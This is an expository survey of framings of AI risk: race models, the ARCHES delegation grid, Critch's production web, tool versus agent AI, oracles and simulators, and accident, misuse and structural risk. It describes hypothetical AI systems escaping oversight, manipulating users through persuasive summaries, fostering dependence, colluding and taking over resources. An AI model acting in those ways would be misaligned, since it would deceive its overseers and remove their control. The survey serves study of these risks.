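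The numbers are not forecasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task people can. With 72 teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the first formula gives a 97 per cent chance of disaster. But the formula treats every team as an equal contender, and most of the programmes never had a realistic chance of winning.

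The result about knowledge is also hard to use as advice, because a field that followed it might become more secretive. EA Forum's entry *AI race* points out that secrecy could make it harder for rivals to trust each other, and adds that public talk of a winner-take-all race may discourage cooperation. If so, the unipolar end of the axis would influence governments as well as the choice of research topics, because a government that believes the winner will take everything has more reason to race.

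Later work on races relaxed some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, and careful developers bear a cost that careless ones avoid and move more slowly. Only careless developers face the danger, so the model fits a product failure better than a global catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of volunteers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development in a similar setting. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk of at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Early habit, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, along with the volunteers' taste for risk.

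In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the assumption that racing is worthwhile at all. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

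The race models belong to both ends of the axis. Armstrong and colleagues' model starts with several teams, but the first AI determines the outcome for everyone and ends the race. Even where several powers survive the race, the usual scenarios involve a few states, companies or AI systems that win, fight or bargain. Things go wrong in these scenarios because one actor skimped on safety, started a war or built an AI with the wrong goals, so the natural remedies are to change that actor's incentives or align its AI.

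### The delegation grid

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI concerned one person delegating a task to one AI system. They called this single/single delegation, where the first term refers to the humans. ARCHES was the most systematic early attempt to look beyond this case, and it classified research by the number of people and AI systems involved. A company or government counts as single if it is organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

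| Delegation | Who delegates to what | Research directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person or institution to one AI system | 12 | Explaining decisions, learning preferences, safe shutdown |
| Single/multi | One person or institution to several AI systems | 8 | Models of coordination, machine communication that people can read |
| Multi/single | Several people or institutions to one AI system | 5 | Sharing control, finding plans that opponents can accept |
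| Multi/multi | Several people or institutions to several AI systems | 4 | Criteria for outside oversight of powerful research groups, stable arrangements that keep a place for humans |

Of the 29 directions, 17 involve more than one human party or more than one AI system. The number of directions in a cell doesn't measure how much work existed there, because Critch and Krueger deliberately sampled from different areas of AI research. They also listed a direction that was useful in several cells only under the earliest one, so the count of four for multi/multi delegation understates how many they thought relevant to it. The gap in the single/multi cell is more informative, because they could describe problems in controlling several systems at once, such as shutting one down after it has copied itself to another, but could suggest no specific research beyond repeating what works for a single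 system.

Critch and Krueger argued that single/single delegation would not last. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, others will demand a share of control, the developers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it. They called this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that progress on single/single delegation could do harm, because companies might release many well-behaved systems before anyone understood how those systems would interact.

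Whether this requires technical work in advance depends on how well people coordinate without it. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason for optimism, since governments signed it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing trading algorithms, is a reason for doubt. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle the question, but they thought it wise to prepare anyway.

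They also created a separate category for catastrophes that no developer is responsible for. In their example, one group runs an AI system that is harmless because it lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, the first group's system learns from it, and the combination is too powerful for anyone to stop. In a slower version, autonomous companies replace human institutions until the companies can sustain an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade and no way to influence how the companies used the Earth's resources.

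### The production web

Critch developed the slower version in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Automated companies make decisions and close deals faster, so the others have to automate too.

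Highly automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries then trade mostly with one another, forming a network Critch calls the production web. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all of the companies' workers, who retire on generous terms. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to understand what is happening. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

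By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer need human approval, and fewer of their activities benefit humans. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details, but humanity still dies out in each version. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate instead of falling behind, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, and strict countries relax their rules or decline. In a fast version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency transform the economy in little more than a year.

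Critch's main argument rests on this repetition. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step, even after someone interferes with part of it. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Convincing the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than convincing one member to go elsewhere alone.

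In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It rewards companies that automate and eliminates those that don't, so aligning or closing one company leaves the pressure in place. Critch thought people should work on the companies and the pressure at the same time, for instance by giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising humans and finding less competitive ways for companies to interact.

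Critch was also trying to get away from the older axes. He sorted his stories into slow and fast multipolar takeoffs but told readers not to concentrate on the speed. He listed earlier examples of this kind of thinking, including the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's 2016 idea of an "ascended economy" that runs without humans. He complained that few people who thought technically about existential risk also thought technically about such processes, although many AI researchers outside the safety community did.

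### Would aligned AI systems solve it?

Several alignment researchers doubted that the production web was a new kind of problem. Vanessa Kosoy thought the AI systems in the story were misaligned with their owners. Kosoy argued that if each system did what its user wanted, users could ask their systems to design better ways of cooperating. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if they thought the others might do the same. But Kosoy accepted that AI systems serving different users might reach outcomes that were worse for all of them, and wanted more research on this.

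Christiano pressed the point by asking about individual decisions. A company whose AI managers serve its shareholders has no reason to value production for its own sake. It can automate, invest and trade as aggressively as any competitor and still eventually give the proceeds to its shareholders. If its AI chief executive saw a catastrophe coming, it could explain the situation to the board. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned companies would work hard to secure them. Christiano accepted that competition could do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space, but he thought people should then discuss the treaties that might prevent it. He also thought preserving human values would reduce efficiency only slightly, even over cosmic timescales.

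Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time has almost no chance of being right a million times in a row. In his version of the story, the AI chief executive follows instructions throughout, and at first it does consult the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, although the AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on this, and antitrust law may prevent them from doing so.

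Much of the disagreement depends on how large a competitive advantage companies gain by leaving people out. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year. If consulting humans reduces the other's growth to 9 per cent, the second company still makes up 39 per cent of their combined size after 50 years. If it reduces growth to 5 per cent, that share falls to 9 per cent. Critch agreed with Christiano that supporting humans would be only a small disadvantage in the long run. He thought the disadvantage could be much larger early on, when companies that aim only to grow might overtake the rest before anyone reached an agreement.

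They also disagreed about where an additional researcher would be most useful. Critch expected technology companies to work on making their systems do what they want anyway, because they profit from it. He saw no comparable incentive for anyone to solve the bargaining problem between companies. Christiano and Kosoy gave alignment priority because aligned systems could help with everything else. People could accept this argument for concentrating on one system and one user without overlooking the multipolar end of the axis. The argument is weakest on timing. Aligned AI can advise a board to slow down, but the board must still persuade its competitors, and in Critch's story it becomes too late to do so while business is still going well.

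### Research on many agents

One project Critch welcomed was already under way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers, proposed studying how AI systems could help people and machines cooperate. Dafoe led FHI's governance programme, and his co-authors specialised in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems in a shared environment. At least one of the most prominent co-authors was outside DeepMind's existing safety team, so the project connected two groups that had mostly worked apart.

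Lewis Hammond and colleagues extended this work in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two delivery robots block a corridor because each is waiting for the other. Conflict occurs when systems have different goals and fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when systems cooperate in a way that harms someone else, as when pricing programs keep prices high without being told to. These failures might occur even if every system involved passes a safety test on its own.

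In December 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argued, as ARCHES had, that most safety methods assume a single powerful AI built by a single institution. Its examples include training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning. If AGI arrives as one system, its developer can test it, correct it and decide when to release it. Tomašev and colleagues thought it might instead arrive as a "patchwork" of less general agents that divide up the work.

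A group of AI agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the task, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses them, and the first then writes up the results. If enough agents can find and hire each other, the network might eventually be able to do anything a person can do. That could happen gradually, or suddenly after someone introduces a better method of assigning tasks. It might go unnoticed, because developers test individual systems and no developer is responsible for the whole network.

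Tomašev and colleagues suggested watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They also proposed several layers of protection. The first is a market cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, with rules that penalise dangerous behaviour. Others include safety standards for individual agents, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The plan relies on the layers failing for different reasons. The first layer may be the hardest to maintain, because agents' commercial value comes largely from access to real customers and money.

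Researchers who did not worry about singletons also focused on single systems. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, say that most AI research centres on single models. They argue mathematically that a set of specialist agents can learn varied tasks from far less data than one general model, provided that something reliably sends each task to the right specialist. Safety researchers who concentrated on one model were partly studying what companies built, which weakens the case that the unipolar end of the axis led them to do so.

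Governments have also begun to fund work on the subject. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by how much authority the agents have in common. An organisation that runs every agent can inspect and change the whole system. Organisations that share a platform have to rely on agreed rules. On the open internet, agents encounter unknown parties and there is no central authority. The first arrangement roughly matches ARCHES's single/multi cell, and the other two match multi/multi.

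Reid and colleagues warn that agents can fail together in ways "no single organisation's controls can reach". They try to identify who could act on each risk, and where nobody could. They examine some failures that would once have belonged to speculative writing about AI, including hidden communication between agents, populations of agents that copy themselves, and agents that take over shared infrastructure. But they focus on interactions between agents and largely leave aside those between agents and humans. In most of Critch's production web, the agents deal with each other very efficiently, and the harm arises because few of those deals still involve people.

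## Tool or agent

The companies in Critch's production web run into trouble because they let software act without human approval. An older proposal, to build advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent, would prevent this because people would decide whether to follow the system's advice.

### A phone call and a critique

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Karnofsky wanted to know why a computer that could predict the consequences of different actions couldn't simply report them. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) carried on by email for about six weeks and then published the exchange. In it Karnofsky sketched a program he called "Google Maps AGI", which works in four steps:

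1. It turns the user's request into a measure of success.
2. It goes through the possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores every outcome and remembers the best.
4. It reports the winning action, with its likely consequences.

Tallinn's doubts were mostly about the second step. He thought a program facing a very hard question might take over more computers to answer it. He also thought anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short "master program" that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next step and carries it out. In his example, the master program asks which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he didn't expect people to do it, because even a greedy owner would do better to take the tool's advice on seizing power than to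 let it act on its own.

Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a tool this powerful would be dangerous in the wrong hands. They disagreed about how likely it was that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build something else. Karnofsky thought it natural to expect all three, while Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10 per cent chance, probably less than 1. Near the end, Karnofsky said they differed more over philosophy and social science, such as how people would use a given kind of AI, than over programming. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to whatever people eventually built.

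A year later, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave the contrast its standard definition. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would lead to and which other actions score well, whereas the agent carries out the action.

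Suppose a driver asks a program for the quickest way across a city, so the measure P is travel time. The program displays a motorway route of 28 minutes, a coast road of 31 minutes and a route through the centre of 40 minutes. The driver hates motorways and picks the coast road. A self-driving car running the same calculation would take the motorway, because P does not include the driver's dislike of motorways. Displaying the routes gives a person the chance to notice what is missing from P.

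Karnofsky thought nearly all software already worked this way, or easily could, and that people should therefore picture AGI as a tool by default. A tool could even help researchers test a goal before they gave it to an agent. As an outsider, he objected that the institute simply assumed AI would be an agent. He cited as an example Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI's likely goals, which defined an AI as a system with goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that it had not written a clear answer to the point about tools. The exchange is unusually direct evidence that researchers had built the assumption of agency into their definitions.

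### Can a tool's advice be safe?

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is hard to turn into a program, though it is simple to say in English. Even a route planner doesn't check every route, and harder problems have far too many possible plans to check. A useful tool therefore has to be good at inventing plans, which can take original research. Mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that beat humanity at such problems would have to do that kind of work itself.

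Explaining a tool's recommendations to its users is also difficult. A chess computer chooses a move by searching billions of positions, and biologists might be unable to check a claim that some DNA sequence codes for a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, pointing out that a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval.

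In *Tools versus agents*, FHI's Stuart Armstrong examined the step in which a tool explains its plan to people. He argued that the best plan for preventing human suffering would probably be a long series of commands that nobody could interpret unaided, so people would rely on the tool's summary. If the tool counted a summary as good whenever people later agreed with it, its top plan might be to kill everyone and describe this as curing everyone. Armstrong added that the tool would favour plans that people never wanted to stop, because a plan achieves little if people abandon it halfway.

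Some readers objected that a tool in Karnofsky's sense doesn't try to get its plans adopted. Whether they were right depends on what the program scores. Suppose plan A would save 90 lives and people would accept it with a probability of 10 per cent, while plan B would save 60 and people would accept it with a probability of 90 per cent. If V is the value of a plan once people carry it out, and q is the chance that they accept it, then

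score if carried out = V, which is 90 for A and 60 for B

score if shown = qV, which is 9 for A and 54 for B

A program that uses the first score recommends A and gains nothing from being persuasive, while one that uses the second recommends B and could raise either plan's score by making that plan sound better than it is. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) relied on this difference to argue that designers can optimise advice for its results without optimising it to win acceptance. He added that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

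### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

By 2011 Bostrom was sorting future AI systems into three types for the book that became *Superintelligence*. The published book has a chapter on those three types and a fourth, tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* uses global warming as an example to illustrate most of these types.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Explains how best to stop global warming, then waits |
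| Genie | Carries out one command at a time | Writes and sends an angry letter to the coal industry, then waits |
| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate | Works to stop global warming without further instructions |
| Tool | Calculates and displays, with no goal of its own | Lists possible policies with a score for each |

Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle had a goal of its own, and people either trapped it in a "box" or tried to make it want to answer helpfully. Bostrom warned that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even a perfectly safe oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage.

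According to *Janus Simulators*, the field's pioneers spent the 2010s writing long scholarly works about which design was safest and how to align it. Much of this work was about agents, including MIRI's work on how to switch them off. Other work was about oracles, boxed systems that answer questions. Tallinn had wanted "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it behaved abnormally. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. One of his designs rewarded the oracle only when nobody read its answer, so that it had nothing to gain by influencing the reader.

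### Why tools might not stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen accepted that a pure tool might be safer but doubted that people would keep using one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, makes an argument from economics and another from learning.

The economic argument is that the faster a tool becomes, the more there is to gain from turning it into an agent. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose software takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it. Removing the person saves 10 per cent of the time. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, it takes 5.4 seconds while the check still takes 60, so removing the person makes the whole process about twelve times faster.

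The person's contribution may also shrink. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the human picked among them. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

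Gwern argued that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. For example, a system searching for a substance's melting point somewhere in a 100-degree range can get within one degree in seven tests if it chooses each test to halve the range. Tests at random temperatures would take something like a hundred. His larger example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned by predicting human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also argued that an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

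The second argument is weaker than the first. Gwern's "actions" include a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine closely, and Karnofsky's tool could do that and still leave every decision to its user. A tool could also ask people to run its experiments, but if it has to wait for them each time, the economic argument applies again.

### Drexler's alternative

Drexler's alternative to a single general agent started from the way companies already offered AI, as separate services such as translation, image recognition and search. Advances in AI automate human tasks one by one, and AI research consists of such tasks, so AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. The eventual result would be what he called comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that together can do almost anything and can develop new services when needed.

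Translation was his main example of how a system can have broad knowledge without a broad goal. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but only to turn one text into another, and then it would stop. People could still build agents as one product among many, but superhuman services would already exist to help contain them.

This suggested different research, because developers would need ways to keep each task bounded, models that predict what people would approve of, and ways to stop several oracles from colluding. Drexler believed that the problems of what AI systems might choose to do were relatively tractable, and that his account drew attention to "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities". Few researchers on either side had made that their main question.

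### Language models

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, a language model. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the sentence "The answer is a question", the model should predict "answer" after "The", "is" after "The answer", and so on.

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus tried to fit the GPT models into the existing categories of agent, oracle, genie and tool. The models can write the speech of a character with plans and goals, but they will just as readily write the speech of that character's enemy, so they don't look like agents with one goal. An oracle should give true answers, but GPT models are trained to produce realistic text, including realistic mistakes, and may continue a question with another question. They follow instructions like a genie only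 in some contexts. People use them as tools, but nobody trained them for any particular task.

Janus proposed calling models like GPT "simulators". The laws of physics govern both people and rocks without sharing anyone's aims, and a model that has learned the patterns of text can similarly generate many different characters without sharing their aims. Janus saw no reason to expect GPT to write predictable text to make its later predictions easier, as some people had suggested, because the model's own output played no part in its training and it was therefore never rewarded for influencing what came next.

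Janus gave good reasons for the field's earlier focus on agents. The theoretical arguments that agents are dangerous remained convincing, and in the 2010s reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn rewards, had seemed the most likely route to AGI. Agents were also useful enough that someone would probably build them. But Janus thought the lack of a name for powerful predictors was both a symptom and a cause of their neglect. That is a strong claim, and the essay contains a simpler explanation. Janus had trained small text-generating networks years earlier and hadn't imagined they could become generally intelligent, because their output was mostly charming nonsense.

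The essay describes models trained only to predict text. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, so the word "agent" now fits better. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his general account of services fitted events quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models.

### The contrast returns

A language model becomes an agent when a program prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, and returns the result to it. This is essentially Tallinn's master program. By 2026 companies were selling agents of this kind that often finished software tasks requiring a day or more of a skilled person's work. Karnofsky had expected people to avoid this step until they were very confident it was safe, but Tallinn and Gwern had been right about the commercial pressure.

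Some researchers responded by deliberately trying to build a tool. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, so its answers would reflect uncertainty when several theories fit. The system could help human scientists, or guard an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. The second use partly answers Gwern's argument, because a guard doesn't have to outcompete agents and can check them much faster than a person can, though someone still has to require companies to use it.

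The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar preference for tools from nearly opposite beliefs. Their "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing a technical breakthrough to do so. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises them as expecting control to stay mainly with people and organisations, while controlling AI takes up more and more of people's work. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, concludes from their view that if AI spreads slowly, through changes that buying more chips can't speed up, laws written now to prevent a catastrophe from AGI would probably aim at the wrong targets.

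According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents that can do a day's programming come close to that, though programming is easier to check than most of what an assistant does.

### Depending on obedient tools

Karnofsky told Tallinn that Google Maps AGI would be safe if its user had good intentions, especially if the user let other people act as a check. He was thinking of one user, but a tool with many users can do harm even if it gives honest answers and everyone means well, as a standard example of Braess's paradox shows.

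Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a navigation app finds a shortcut that takes almost no time and connects the two narrow roads, so a driver can avoid both wide ones. This is the fastest way for any individual, so the app recommends it to everybody. Each narrow road now carries all 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80 minutes. A driver who ignores the app and takes a wide road needs 85.

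In this example the tool has no goal of its own and does exactly what each user asks. The harm comes from the number of people who follow it. Classifying a system as a tool or an agent doesn't draw attention to this harm, because the axis separates systems by whether they act on their own. It doesn't draw attention to dependence either, since a navigation system is still a tool even if every driver in a town has forgotten the way.

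Gwern knew this, and mentioned Braess's paradox, complaints about navigation apps in Los Angeles, and drivers becoming "appendages" of the tool. He observed that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, that they lose the skill to check them, and that the pressure of work was turning American drone operators into rubber stamps. Together, these observations explain most of how people could lose influence by delegating. But he used them to argue that a human check is worth little and that companies will therefore remove it, so he still concluded that tools would give way to agents.

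In 2012, Armstrong pointed out that most plans would work better if the AI supervised them, so a tool would rank highly any plan that made people keep coming back for more advice. He treated this as a way for a superintelligent tool to escape control. But an ordinary adviser can also become indispensable without intending to, if its advice is good.

Drexler's report has short sections on bad actors, disruptive applications, and seductive and addictive applications. It also has a chapter on delegation, which argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. Machines may have to make tactical decisions because speed matters, but quality matters more in strategy, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest an excellent option. Drexler considered the danger of delegating strategic decisions but judged it small, expecting senior decision-makers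 to keep their authority.

The weak point is the assumption that having authority means having influence. An executive who always accepts the best-scoring option keeps the authority to refuse it but may no longer have any basis for doing so. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* noted that this doesn't require a general agent, since chief executives could defer to many AI systems, each competent in a narrow area.

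Narayanan and Kapoor, who saw AI as a normal technology, gave the most weight to social harms such as job losses, inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding. They thought these harms mattered more than a takeover by misaligned AI. They considered them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, partly because they expected people to stay in control. That expectation depends on whether the people whose job is to control AI can tell when to overrule it. Human players in advanced chess could always overrule the computer, but by about 2007 they often lost because they did.

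## Accident or misuse

Anyone who investigates a disaster involving an AI system will probably ask whether somebody meant it to happen. By the late 2010s, this question had become a standard way to divide the field of AI safety. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use an AI system for a bad purpose.

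Misuse was an old subject in computing. Two specialists in computer risk, Neumann and Parker, listed classes of computer misuse in 1989. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) points out that the word "misuse" implies a deliberate act and so leaves out failures caused by oversights. In AI, though, the agenda for accidents came before the one for misuse.

### One paper for each half

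Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office cleaning robot as their example. If the designer specifies the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase to clean faster, or disable its own vision so it finds no mess. If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the robot may throw away somebody's phone. Even with the right objective, a robot that is still learning may try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

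The vase gives an idea of the research this led to. A designer can't list everything the robot shouldn't break, so one proposal was to penalise change in general:

reward = reward for the task − λ d(s, s₀)

Here s is the present state of the room, s₀ is its starting state, d is the distance between them and λ is the weight of the penalty. But this robot would also have a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stayed passive, but "passive" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Researchers could study such problems with one designer and one machine.

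"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not cover privacy, security, fairness, economics or policy, although Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on them. They also drew partly on the contrast between tools and agents, treating systems that only make recommendations as having relatively little potential for harm. They noted that people often used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) became the founding text on misuse two years later. It considered technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks more precise and harder to trace. For example, a fraudster who writes a personal message to each victim can reach only a few people, but a program could write to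 thousands. The report recommended that researchers think about harmful uses before they publish and borrow practices from computer security.

Brundage and colleagues considered only harm that somebody intends. They excluded indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, and threats from "the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors". Their examples of the second kind were competitors who neglect safety to stay ahead, and conflicts that get out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called these threats real, important and urgent, and left them for further study.

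Each paper had a sensible scope, but neither covered harm that involves no malfunction or malicious actor. Nobody overlooked this kind of harm. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers, and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, helped name the missing category in 2019.

### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare, that the division into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". They thought the division had been useful but directed attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a person misuses the technology or a system behaves unexpectedly. People who look only at that step tend to propose ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology, punishment for culprits or better engineering. Each of these is meant to change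 one agent, for example by denying a malicious user access or making an engineer more careful.

Their first example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and could only mobilise fully. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so an investigator who looked only for accidents and misuse would have had no reason to study the timetables.

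Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed adding a "structural perspective", which examines how a technology shapes people's environment and incentives, and how these in turn shape the technology. Its starting assumption is that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. They compared such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

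Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose 50 skiers cross a slope, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 92.3%

If 50 skiers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of triggering an avalanche, the chance of at least one avalanche is 92.3 per cent. Keeping one skier at home reduces it only to 91.9 per cent, while a slope gentle enough to cut each skier's chance to 0.5 per cent reduces it to 22 per cent. But with only two skiers on the original slope, keeping one at home reduces the risk from 9.75 to 5 per cent, so individual behaviour matters a great deal. How well the argument for focusing on conditions rather than individual behaviour applies to AI depends partly on how many developers could cause the harm in question.

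### Submarines and a switched-off brake

The structural perspective covers effects in two directions. One is AI's effect on structure, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the clearest case in nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, meaning that a state can still retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines and needs only one to survive. If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If AI helps it analyse sensor data and raises the chance for each submarine to 95 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. (This treats the ten attempts as independent, which real ones would not be.)

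A government that fears losing its submarines has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. A resulting war might not involve any AI weapons, and the AI that analysed the data might have worked perfectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was. They made similar arguments about cyberattacks and about economic harms, since AI might favour large companies, replace workers and make personal data more profitable to collect.

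Structure also affects AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the system had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

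The crash fits the argument less neatly than the railways do, because one team could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. The structural claim is that other teams are likely to make similar trade-offs if they face the same pressure from their managers and the market, and a single crash is weak evidence for that.

Legislatures and courts can change the incentives for every company in a country through regulation and liability, but no authority above countries can do the same for governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If every government takes that position, they may all adopt the weapons as soon as each suspects the others of doing so.

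Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI policy efforts should include more work on shared norms and institutions, which need an agreed definition of the problem, a way to monitor compliance and a credible punishment for breaking the rules. They also wanted social scientists and historians to join the field, because many of them study how segregation, climate change or war can come about without anyone wanting it. People who worked on accidents looked to machine-learning engineers, and those who worked on misuse looked to experts on other technologies with harmful uses, such as biotechnology. Few social scientists other than economists had yet taken much interest in AI. If that is right, the field lacked both a term for structural risk and the skills to study it.

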